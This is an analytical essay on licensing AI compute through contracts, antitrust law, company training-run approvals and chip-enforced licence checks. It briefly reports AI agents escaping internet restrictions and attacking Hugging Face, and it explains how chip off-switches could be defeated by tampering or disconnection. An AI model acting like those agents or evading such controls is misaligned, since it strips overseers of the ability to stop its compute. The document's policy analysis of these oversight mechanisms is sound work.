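The 2025 driver agreement gives Nvidia other powers that would suit a safety licence. Nvidia can revoke the licence, which also ends automatically if the customer breaks any term or sues Nvidia over the software. Customers must supply reasonable information to verify that they are complying. To reach people who rent GPUs, Nvidia (2018) attached another agreement to the driver in the virtual machine image that a cloud provider gives its customers. A chipmaker can therefore have a contract with a developer that has never bought a chip.

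Nvidia also sells subscriptions to software for data-centre GPUs. Under its enterprise terms, the customer's rights depend on the order form, the product's limits and payment of the fees. The main package, Nvidia AI Enterprise, has had a list price of about $4,500 per GPU a year, or $45 million a year for 10,000 GPUs. A frontier developer can do without it, because the basic driver and Nvidia's CUDA programming tools are free. Nvidia's software for sharing one GPU among several virtual machines has stricter licensing and slows down if it can't get a licence from a licence server.

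Intel has sold customers permission to use parts of processors they already owned. In 2010 it offered buyers of a cheap desktop chip a $50 code that unlocked more of the chip's memory cache, and withdrew the offer the next year. From 2023, under the name Intel On Demand, customers could pay to activate dormant features of some Xeon server processors, such as circuits that speed up encryption. These were general-purpose processors, and Intel's only condition was payment. A chip company could instead require an audit report before it unlocks a feature.

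Cloud providers have the most control because they keep the chips. Google and Microsoft both require prior approval for mining cryptocurrency on their clouds, which amounts to a private licence for one use of computing. They could require approval for very large training runs too. As Ansari explains, providers already record each customer's chip-hours, accelerator types and network layout for billing and fraud detection, so they could often spot a customer who had trained without approval. These records don't cover chips that the customer owns or rents elsewhere.

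### What a seller can still control

Nvidia holds thousands of patents, but it can't use them to control a chip after selling it. In the leading case, *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), Lexmark had sold some printer cartridges at a discount to customers who promised to use them once and not pass them on. Impression Products refilled and resold the empty cartridges, and Lexmark sued for patent infringement. The Supreme Court held that a sale ends the seller's patent rights in the item, whatever the customer has promised and even if the sale takes place abroad. In *Quanta v. LG* (2008), the Court had already stopped LG from enforcing its patents against computer makers that bought their chips from Intel, which had a licence from LG.

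Lexmark could still have sued its own customers for breaking their promises. A chipmaker can likewise make a buyer agree to safety audits and claim damages if the buyer refuses, though it would struggle to show that a missed audit had cost it anything. Someone who bought the chips second-hand wouldn't have made the promise.

Copyright offers more control, because the chips are useless without software and the chipmaker can license the software instead of selling it. In *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), a federal appeals court held that customers don't own their copy of a program if the company specifies that it is licensing the program, significantly restricts transfers and imposes notable limits on use. Nvidia's driver agreement seems to meet that test.

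Breaking a software licence isn't always copyright infringement. The same court ruled in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) that people who used a bot to play World of Warcraft had broken their contract but hadn't infringed copyright, because the ban on bots had nothing to do with copying the game. A chipmaker would therefore do better to make an audit a condition of installing the driver than to rely on a promise to train models safely. In the EU, a permanent software licence granted for a fee can count as a sale, so the customer can pass the copy on even if the licence bans transfers (*UsedSoft v. Oracle*, 2012). It is uncertain whether a free driver for a $25,000 chip would fall under that rule.

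Customers could also try to write their own software. Nvidia has published part of its Linux driver as open source since 2022, but the CUDA libraries are proprietary, and the chips accept only Nvidia-signed firmware (the low-level software that runs on the chip itself).

Leasing avoids most of these difficulties, because the chipmaker still owns the chip and can make its conditions part of the lease. But American commercial law treats a lease as a sale on credit if the customer can't cancel it and its term covers the chip's whole useful life.

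### Firmware updates that depend on an audit

Suppose a chipmaker requires every developer with 10,000 or more of its AI chips to pass an independent safety audit before receiving firmware updates. One developer, with $250 million worth of these chips, refuses the audit.

If the developer bought the chips, they keep working as before. The chipmaker may withhold updates it never promised. Nvidia's driver agreement doesn't oblige it to provide updates, though a paid support contract might. Switching the chips off remotely would be much riskier for the chipmaker, since it would be disabling someone else's property. Without updates, the developer would lose bug fixes and support for newer software, but it could probably carry on for a year or two, long enough to train several models.

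The rule could also make things worse. A developer that doesn't receive a security fix is easier to hack, and thieves might steal the weights of the models that worried the chipmaker. Under a better rule, the chipmaker would give security fixes to everyone and withhold only performance improvements.

If the developer leases the chips and the lease requires the audit, refusing the audit is a breach, and the chipmaker can end the lease and demand the chips back. The chips would fill some 1,250 servers in the developer's building, so if the developer refused entry, the chipmaker would need a court order to recover them. A bankruptcy could delay recovery further, but the developer would eventually have to stop using the chips.

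| | Chips sold | Chips leased |
|---|---|---|
| Can the chipmaker withhold updates? | Yes, unless it promised them | Yes, if the lease allows it |
| Can it make the developer stop using the chips? | Generally no | Yes, by ending the lease and going to court if necessary |
| Can the developer pass the chips to someone who hasn't agreed to an audit? | Yes, though the new owner still needs a software licence | No, unless the lease allows it |
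| Who loses if the chips become obsolete? | The developer | Mostly the chipmaker |

The last row helps explain why chipmakers prefer to sell. A company that leased its accelerators would wait years for money it now receives soon after delivery, and customers who disliked the audit could go to a competitor. Cloud companies already own chips and rent them out, so they could adopt the condition with much less disruption.

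### When one company refuses to deal

American competition law generally lets a company choose its customers. The Supreme Court said so in *Colgate* (1919), and held in *Trinko* (2004) that even a monopolist rarely has to deal with its rivals. Qualcomm, which makes modem chips for phones, refused to sell them to any phone maker that hadn't first taken a licence to its patents. The Federal Trade Commission challenged this "no license, no chips" policy, but an appeals court found in 2020 that it didn't break antitrust law. Requiring buyers to pass a safety audit would be easier to justify in one respect, because the chipmaker wouldn't earn anything from the audit.

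The chipmaker would have to hold all customers to the same standard, though. Nvidia has invested in several frontier developers, and if it audited them leniently while refusing their competitors, the audit would look like a way of protecting its investments.

A chipmaker's legal risk also depends on when it imposes the firmware rule. Kodak stopped selling spare parts for its copiers to independent repair companies, and in *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992) the Supreme Court let the repairers' case go to trial. Kodak faced competition when it sold new copiers, but it might still have had power over owners who couldn't easily switch to another brand. A chipmaker that imposed the rule on chips it had already sold would be vulnerable to the same argument. Customers who knew about the rule before they paid would have a much weaker complaint.

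A chipmaker that offered only leases might also face an antitrust objection. IBM refused for years to sell its data-processing machines, and in 1956 it settled an American antitrust case partly by agreeing to sell them on terms that didn't favour leasing.

EU law is stricter with dominant companies. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids them to impose unfair trading conditions, with fines of up to 10 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. They also usually need an objective reason to cut off an existing customer, and safety may not count as such a reason. Hilti, a maker of nail guns, tried to keep customers from using other companies' nails and claimed that those nails were dangerous. In 1991 an EU court replied that Britain had laws and authorities to deal with dangerous products, and that it was not a dominant company's job to remove them on its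 own initiative.

A chipmaker could argue that that case doesn't apply to customer audits, because they wouldn't exclude competing chips. Its legal position would be stronger if a regulator had asked for the audits.

Chinese law could be another obstacle. When China approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020, it required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair and non-discriminatory terms. In September 2025, the Chinese competition regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the law and its commitments in that deal.

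### When rivals agree on a rule

The legal risk is much greater if competitors adopt the rule together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts condemn some agreements "per se", without examining their market effects, and judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Individuals can go to prison for up to ten years, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses.

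If Nvidia and AMD agreed to refuse chips to any developer without an audit, that would be a joint boycott. It would be harder to defend than the same rule imposed by Nvidia alone, because the developer would lose its main alternative. An agreement among frontier developers not to run more than 100,000 H100s each before a certain date would resemble a cartel that limits production, which is one of the clearest per se violations.

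Arguing that they were trying to prevent a catastrophe may not help the developers. An association of engineers once argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, since low bids could lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), refusing to accept that competition itself was unreasonable. Holland & Knight think that no safety justification is likely to save an agreement that a court classifies as a naked restriction of output. They see a better chance for companies that invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own timetable.

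InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a proposal that OpenAI published late in 2026. All frontier developers would observe shared limits on how capable their models may become, and each would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before exceeding one. Capability would be measured mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits. Antitrust law would matter less if governments did, but if the companies enforced the limits against one another, a developer whose model was held back could sue. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories, so the companies might be unable to agree on who had reached a limit.

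American officials have been sceptical of requests for an antitrust exemption. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson's reaction: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, argued that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it.

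Kanter is probably right about sharing information on a security flaw. The agencies said in 2014 that companies could generally exchange technical details of cyber threats, but that statement didn't cover the pace of development or the timing of releases. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and hadn't replaced them by mid-2026, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*, an aicentral blog post critical of the laboratories' cooperation. A company that wants more certainty can describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would challenge it.

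Congress may be considering a narrower exemption, proposed by Senators Banks and Schiff, for companies that share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, relaying a Bloomberg report, describes the proposal as part of the annual defence bill. If the proposal covers chipmakers, it would let Nvidia warn AMD about a dangerous customer, but it doesn't appear to let the two companies agree to cut that customer off.

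According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. A certificate from the body could serve as the basis for a private chip licence if each chipmaker decided separately whether to require one. Federal law gives qualifying standards organisations some antitrust protection, including rule-of-reason treatment and limited damages. The founders would still need to open the process to competitors and judge everyone by published criteria, or a newcomer could complain that its rivals were deciding whether it could buy chips.

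### Section 708 of the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the DPA lets companies make some of these agreements lawfully. The President can bring competitors together to draw up a "voluntary agreement" for the national defence, and companies that follow it have a defence against civil and criminal antitrust claims. LawAI suggests that developers could use this procedure to adopt common safety standards or set a pace for growth in training runs, which might produce "an effective voluntary pseudo-licensing regime" without new legislation. Chipmakers could also use it to agree on audits for their largest customers.

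The government has to take part throughout. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* sets out the main requirements:

- The President, or an agency acting for him, initiates the agreement.
- Officials announce the meetings and normally hold them in public.
- The Attorney General consults the FTC chairman and finds that the agreement is necessary for national defence and that no less restrictive alternative could reasonably achieve the same aim.
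- The government ordinarily publishes the agreement, and the Attorney General reports on it every year.

The defence covers only conduct that complies with the agreement and isn't a deliberate attempt to break antitrust law. There are no published court decisions on its limits. It also wouldn't apply in Europe, where Nvidia and AMD would still need an argument under EU competition law. An agreement binds only those who join it, so a chipmaker that stayed out could keep selling to unaudited developers.

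No administration appears to have used section 708 for AI. The Trump administration has used it twice in its second term, for munitions and for nuclear fuel. The White House accord that the AI companies signed in September 2026 doesn't seem to have gone through this procedure, so signing it gives them no antitrust defence. Section 708 remains in force even when most of the Act lapses.

The nuclear-fuel agreement lets companies coordinate to produce more. Using the section to limit some customers' supply of chips would be more unusual, since supporters would have to show that giving certain developers less computing power helps national defence. The Act's broad definition of national defence makes that argument possible, and the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face makes it more plausible. But the Attorney General would also have to reject milder options, such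 as having each chipmaker demand an audit on its own.

### Permission to train, from inside the company

Frontier developers have begun to require permission for their own training runs. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that no frontier run using reinforcement learning should continue without structured safety documentation. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear plants.

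Several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists the head of the research department or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers responsible for a run would answer in their performance reviews for its safety case and any incident. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only RL training, not internal or public deployment. That November, OpenAI extended the idea in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before its release.

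OpenAI has also built software that can enforce its decisions. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* describes a central service that gives every research job an identifier. Before a model produces an answer, the program running it must get permission from the service, which blocks the request if someone has stopped the job. Any job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case. A stop takes effect within 35 seconds, and if the service fails, every model under its control must wait. This is probably the closest thing in use to a licence for running AI chips, although OpenAI both requests and grants the permission.

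Other developers have comparable commitments, though these mostly concern a model's abilities rather than each training run. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that they set conditions for halting development if safeguards aren't good enough. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, while Google DeepMind's internal councils approve the response. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) explains that the voluntary White House accord adds third-party auditors and an independent committee of directors.

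A developer's authority over its own training runs is hardly in doubt. The developer owns or rents the chips and employs the people who use them, so its managers can stop a run without having to consider patents, leases or the major questions doctrine.

OpenAI has used that authority. In August 2026 it paused RL training of models intended for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports significant costs and delays from the new security rules. Monitoring alone added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing used to run the monitored models. OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions, and resumed training on 1 October. Anthropic has said it delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks, independently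 of any incident. These pauses are good evidence that a company will accept some delay for safety. But OpenAI's pauses followed security failures, so they don't show that a manager would veto a profitable run because the safety case looked weak.

Conflicts of interest are the main weakness of internal permission. After an explosion killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to get a government regulator to accept their safety case before a platform could operate. Under OpenAI's proposal, the people who write the safety case and the people who approve it work for the same company, and many of them presumably own shares in it. Giving each reviewer a veto helps, because one determined person can stop a run, but the company still chooses the reviewers and can replace them.

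OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in early October shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge whether staff can object freely. The researchers warned that their removal could discourage others from speaking openly about risks. OpenAI said it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

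In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, but cannot ask them to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. None of the four assessors appears to have a veto. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

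### The case for and against company rules

The strongest practical argument for company rules is that companies can act faster than agencies. OpenAI's staff are expected to pause a suspicious training job if they can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes, whereas a well-designed public licence might allow an agency 60 days for a decision. Companies also have information that BIS would have to request. A developer sees how a model behaves during training, and a cloud provider sees which chips are working together.

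Critics reply that nobody elected these companies. The Pentagon made that argument in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to allow unrestricted military use of its models or lose its contract. Anthropic's remaining objections were to mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Mondaq's *The Compulsion Paradox And The Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* summarises the government's case that Congress, the courts and the chain of command, rather than a supplier's contract, should determine what the military may do. When Anthropic refused, the government declared it a supply-chain risk.

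The argument about democratic authority is serious, and it applies more strongly to chips. If a developer restricts its own model, customers can use another, but if Nvidia decided which companies could train frontier models, a rejected company would have few alternatives and no right of appeal. Still, the government's conduct in that dispute doesn't make official control look safer. Officials had also threatened to use the DPA's compulsory powers, though a lawyer quoted in AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) said that nobody had ever used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service. A company that wants to keep a safety condition may therefore need legal protection from the government as well as from its customers.

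Company rules are also easy to drop. A chipmaker can waive an audit for a customer that threatens to go elsewhere, and developers reserve the right to revise their safety policies. The pressure to do so will be greatest when a competitor is ahead and a pause would set a company back the most. Rivals could reassure one another with a joint commitment, but antitrust law treats such agreements between competitors most harshly.

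Some statutes now make it harder for companies to break their voluntary rules. OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May that relates its internal practices to California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, which is 1 per cent of the cost of a $100 million training run. A developer can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

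## Licences that the chip itself enforces

A developer that ignores a permit or breaks a contract can keep its chips running until a regulator or court intervenes. A hardware-enforced licence would stop the chips before then. This method is usually called offline licensing because the chip can check its permission without an internet connection. No AI accelerator on sale appears to work this way, so the evidence consists of designs, estimates and comparisons with other products.

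*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares a licence enforced by the chip to a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computing. The paper assumes that a law or company policy has already authorised the scheme. The chip can check who signed a licence, but not whether the signer had the right to require one.

### From request to permission

Offline licensing relies on a pair of linked numbers called keys. The authority that grants licences keeps the private key secret and signs messages with it. Anyone who has the public key can confirm that a signature is genuine but can't produce one. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives what Ansari considers the most detailed design. It works roughly as follows:

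1. The manufacturer builds the authority's public key into the chip.
2. The chip creates a fresh random number, and the owner sends it to the authority.
3. If the authority approves, it signs a permission for that number, with an allowance of computing.
4. The owner loads the permission, and the chip checks the signature and the number.
5. The chip adds the allowance to a counter, which runs down as the chip works.
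6. When the counter reaches zero, the chip stops until the owner loads a new permission.

The fresh number prevents an owner from using the same permission twice. Petrie's numbers are 128 bits long, and he estimates a chance of about 10<sup>-25</sup> that a new one matches any of 36 trillion earlier ones.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes an older version that doesn't use the random number. Each permission names one chip and includes a serial number, and the chip rejects any serial number that isn't higher than the last one it accepted. Petrie's sample permission allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, which would last an H100 about six days.

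With serial numbers, a data centre's owner can store several permissions as a reserve, but can also hoard them before a shutdown. Using a random number instead makes hoarding much harder. However, the counter in the 2025 design returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so after a power cut the operator would need new permissions for every chip before restarting.

A chip without a valid licence could slow down instead of stopping. Ansari describes a proposal from RAND, an American research organisation, under which an unlicensed chip falls back to 1 per cent of its performance, so that ten thousand H100s would do the work of a hundred. Finer control may be possible. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, used a simulated A100 to test circuits that restrict a chip's access to its own memory. Cutting one memory resource to an eighth reduced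 performance by up to 80 per cent, and the chip settled at its new speed in well under a thousandth of a second.

### Why the permission has to expire

A chip can be designed to stop working unless the authority keeps renewing its permission to run. An owner who disconnects the chip also blocks the renewals, so the chip stops when its current permission expires. If chips instead ran until the authority sent a stop signal, an owner could block the signal by unplugging a cable. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls expiring permission the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch.

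The drawback is that silence also stops lawful owners. If the authority's computers fail, or its staff fall behind, the chips stop just as they would after a refusal. A longer allowance protects owners from such delays but also gives an owner who has lost permission more time to compute. For a cluster of 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed, the trade-off looks like this:

| Length of each permission | Longest interruption a compliant owner can survive | Operations still possible after the last permission |
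|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 3.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| 7 days | 7 days | 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 90 days | 90 days | 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

With a 90-day permission, a developer could finish a training run three times the EU's threshold after the authority had decided to stop it. A one-week permission seems a reasonable compromise for a large cluster, if owners can't hoard permissions. Small clusters could have much longer permissions, because they can do less computation in the same time.

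### Three places to put the check

Petrie's 2025 design scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block checks its own permission and controls some minor but necessary step, such as sending data left or right. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, and an H100 has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would take up

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 40{,}000}{80{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.5\%$$

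of the chip. Someone trying to unlock it would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them, and then repeat the work on the next chip. The blocks could use standard components, but they would complicate the chip's layout, and a fault in them could stop a chip that had permission. The paper reports no prototype.

A second approach, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), puts the check in a separate "guarantee processor" sealed in a tamper-resistant enclosure with the AI chip. Data entering or leaving the chip passes through this processor, so it can apply more detailed rules than an on-off switch. For example, it could let the owner run finished models freely but require permission for a very large training run. If the enclosure detects an intrusion, it erases the chip's secret keys and can disable the chip permanently. Ansari points out that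 one processor is easier to protect than thousands of blocks but is also a single point of failure, and that nobody has published a figure for how much it would slow the chip.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that an outside team would need $10 million to $100 million to develop a working version. They guess that buyers would tolerate a cost increase of 1 or 2 per cent ordinarily and 5 per cent if regulators required the feature, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million on $250 million worth of H100s. Those figures are targets, since nobody has built the device. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use, whereas Ansari reports an assessment that found no functional prototypes of on-chip mechanisms. Both could be right, because a power meter is only one component of a system that verifies permissions and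 blocks a chip.

The cheapest option reuses parts that chips already have. The H100 contains counters that record operations, memory traffic and power use, and engineers could add logic that compares the count with a licensed maximum. Petrie's 2024 design takes this approach, counting clock cycles and requiring only new firmware. He estimated that a chipmaker could produce a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. More than two years later, no proof of concept appears to be public. Ansari considers existing counters the weakest of the three designs against a determined owner, because they were built for debugging and software can access them.

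| | Many small blocks | Guarantee processor | Existing counters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness | Needs research and development | Needs research and development | Much of the hardware exists; the licence check doesn't |
| Cost | About 0.5 per cent of an H100's transistors | $10 million to $100 million to develop | Mostly engineering time |
| Time | Years to design and build, then years to spread | 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips, if built in | 3 to 6 months to develop; up to a year to deploy |
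| Prototype | None reported | A power-measuring device only | None published |
| Main weakness | Hard to change once built | Everything depends on one enclosure | Poor protection against tampering |

The range of 3.7 to 7.9 years is the sum of one to four years to change the leading chip designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to make the old ones useless for frontier work. If Nvidia began in January 2027, the feature would cover frontier training sometime between late 2030 and late 2034. If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a training run that takes 10,000 H100s today would take about 170 in late 2030 and two in late 2034. A built-in licence check could therefore still control the largest training runs of the 2030s, but it would probably come too late to control abilities that today's largest clusters can produce.

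The main technical doubt is whether the chips can resist physical tampering. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) judges that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust, and notes that a flaw could mean replacing millions of them. A domestic regulator needs less protection, because inspectors can visit a known data centre and its owner would have to unlock thousands of chips without leaving traces. A smuggler with a hidden cluster would not face inspections, and a hostile government could work openly for years on defeating the security features. Ansari recommends counters for domestic rules, where cloud providers cooperate, and sealed processors for international use. This division is sensible, but if cloud providers cooperate, a duty to report would be nearly as effective as counters.

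### The export rule on licence keys

American export law already covers the permissions, although the chips that would need them don't exist. In December 2024, in a rule in the Federal Register (2024), BIS clarified how the EAR treat software keys. Under the resulting section of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Transfer of access information and export, reexport, and transfer (in-country)* (2024), a key that lets someone use hardware, or renews a licence to use it, needs the same authorisation as the hardware. (On paper, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *U.S. Export Controls on Software License Keys*, a hardware key goes under the matching entry for software.)

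If the exporter obtained a licence for the chip, that licence also covers the key. If BIS wanted to reconsider the owner each week, it would therefore have to write any limit on renewals into the original licence. BIS licences normally last four years, so an owner who ran a chip for longer might need a new licence just to receive keys.

The rule has a greater effect on chips that needed no licence when they left the United States. If BIS later imposes a licence requirement on the hardware, every subsequent key needs a licence too. Suppose a Malaysian company bought 1,000 accelerators in 2025, when it needed no licence, and each chip required a weekly key from California. After BIS added Malaysia to its list in November 2026, the seller would have needed a licence to send the next key. Without one, the chips would have stopped within a week. With expiring keys, each new restriction would apply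 to equipment that the owner had already bought lawfully, whereas ordinary export controls have much less effect on chips already in place.

The rule makes an exception for keys that unlock "dormant functionality". ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* takes this to mean extra features on a product that already works, like the server functions that Intel sold by code. A seller would have a weak argument that the missing 99 per cent of performance is "dormant" in a chip shipped at 1 per cent of its speed, because a weekly permission renews the use of the chip, and the section expressly mentions renewals. Under the same section, a new feature can change how BIS classifies the product, so shipping an H100 locked wouldn't exempt it from the TPP limits.

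BIS would have less control over a key that a Japanese ministry signed in Tokyo. Because that key would not be exported from the United States, BIS would have to show that the key was subject to the EAR. The rule also doesn't require any manufacturer to build a chip that needs keys.

### Who could require the feature

BIS could probably require a licence check on chips that already need an export licence by making the check a condition of that licence, the same method as for location verification. The Chip Security Act's June text would leave that power unchanged. The condition clearly relates to export control, because a smuggled chip would stop working. BIS would have a weaker case for using the check to halt a training run in Germany that broke no export rule.

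The best precedent for chips sold inside the United States comes from television regulation. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission ordered manufacturers to build digital receivers that would obey a "broadcast flag", a code limiting what viewers could copy. The federal appeals court in Washington struck down the order in 2005 because the commission had authority over transmissions but not over what a receiver did afterwards. BIS's authority is similarly limited to exports, so it does not cover a chip running in Texas. But Congress can require built-in controls directly, as it did in 1996 when it required most new televisions to contain the V-chip, which lets parents block programmes.

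The V-chip was only a product standard, since parents held the controls. A statute on AI chips would have to require the feature and also specify who needs a licence, on what grounds the authority may refuse one, and what happens to someone who disables the check. Existing law may not cover disabling the check. In 2004 a federal appeals court ruled against the printer company Lexmark, which had invoked the copyright rules on digital locks to protect the check its printers used to recognise approved cartridges.

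*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a 2025 proposal that would require continuous licensing for chips that run a defined class of frontier models. Governments could also adopt continuous licensing by treaty. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight treaty proposals, three of which include it. A chipmaker could also add it without any law, just as Nvidia chose to limit cryptocurrency mining on some graphics cards in 2021.

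### Who would hold the signing keys

Whoever holds the private key can let any chip run or stop it by withholding permission. Petrie argued in 2024 that chipmakers probably shouldn't decide who gets permission, because they have commercial interests, such as avoiding the bad publicity of a refusal. He would let them deliver the permissions, since they already have the servers.

The authority can divide the power among *n* key-holders and require signatures from *k* of them. A thief would then have to steal *k* keys to forge permissions, and *n* − *k* + 1 holders would have to refuse to sign before the chips stopped.

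| Signatures required | Keys a thief must steal | Holders who must refuse to stop a chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |

Requiring two of the three holders to sign a licence is a reasonable compromise. If all three must sign, theft becomes hard, but any one of them can shut down an industry by refusing. If one signature is enough, an owner can apply to whichever holder is most lenient. Inside the United States, the holders could be BIS, a second agency and an independent custodian that obeyed court orders. The custodian and the second agency could then carry out a judge's ruling even if BIS delayed.

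If the check ran in firmware, the chipmaker would keep some power under any of these arrangements, because it signs the firmware and could release a version without the check. Permanently wired keys avoid that problem, but nobody can replace them after a theft. Petrie therefore suggests different keys for different batches of chips. Losing a key could be worse than having it stolen, because the authority could no longer sign anything for the chips that rely on it, and they would never run again. Backups protect against loss but increase the risk of theft.

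### When the authority refuses

An owner who wrongly loses a chip-enforced licence can't keep operating while a court decides, which is sometimes possible with an ordinary licence. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per chip, 10,000 idle H100s would cost the owner $480,000 a day.

Under section 558 of the US Administrative Procedure Act, if the holder of a licence for a continuing activity applies for renewal in good time, the old licence doesn't expire until the agency has decided. A chip that enforces its own licence would still stop on the original expiry date, even though the developer was legally entitled to keep using it. A domestic statute could fix this by requiring the authority to keep signing short-term permissions until an appeal ended, except in an emergency that a judge confirmed within days.

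Export cases offer less protection, because ECRA exempts BIS from section 558 and from ordinary judicial review. Anyone BIS refuses can appeal to the head of the agency, but the refusal normally stays in force during the appeal. A Malaysian owner could also sue in Malaysia, but a Malaysian judge could not compel a key-holder in Washington to sign.

If a chipmaker held the key, the owner's rights would depend mainly on the contract. A buyer should insist on a promise to supply permissions for the life of the chip, with damages for each day of wrongful delay and a duplicate key held by an independent third party in case the chipmaker goes bankrupt. The owner could also bring a takings claim against the government, under the principles that apply to other restrictions on chips, but compensation would come years later and wouldn't restart the chip.

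Petrie and colleagues propose that chips always allow a baseline set of uses, such as work on small clusters, that no authority can revoke. This could soften the effect of a refused licence. A hospital, for example, could keep its eight chips running through any dispute. The baseline has to be low enough that a developer can't use it for frontier training. It also has to be right the first time, because nobody can repair a security flaw in it without the owner's help.

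### Security and the Clipper chip

Nvidia rejected the idea in August 2025, days after Chinese regulators questioned it about backdoors. David Reber, its chief security officer, wrote that Nvidia's chips have no kill switches and shouldn't have any. He argued that a control outside the owner's reach is a permanent weakness that hackers would find, and he cited the Clipper chip as a warning.

The Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip in 1993. It encrypted telephone calls, and the government kept a copy of each chip's key, divided between two agencies, so that investigators with legal authority could listen in. Adoption was voluntary, though officials encouraged it through government purchases and easier export rules. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. Few people bought the phones, and the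 project had effectively ended by 1996.

The comparison with Clipper is only partly fair to offline licensing. Clipper's keys could decrypt private conversations, whereas a thief with a signing key for chip permissions could run chips but not read the owner's data. Clipper's customers could also switch to free encryption software, but a frontier developer has no free substitute for an H100. Still, the history shows that dividing a key between two offices of one government doesn't reassure people who distrust that government. It also shows that outside experts can find a flaw that a project's designers missed, which is a good reason to publish the design of a licence check before anyone depends on it.

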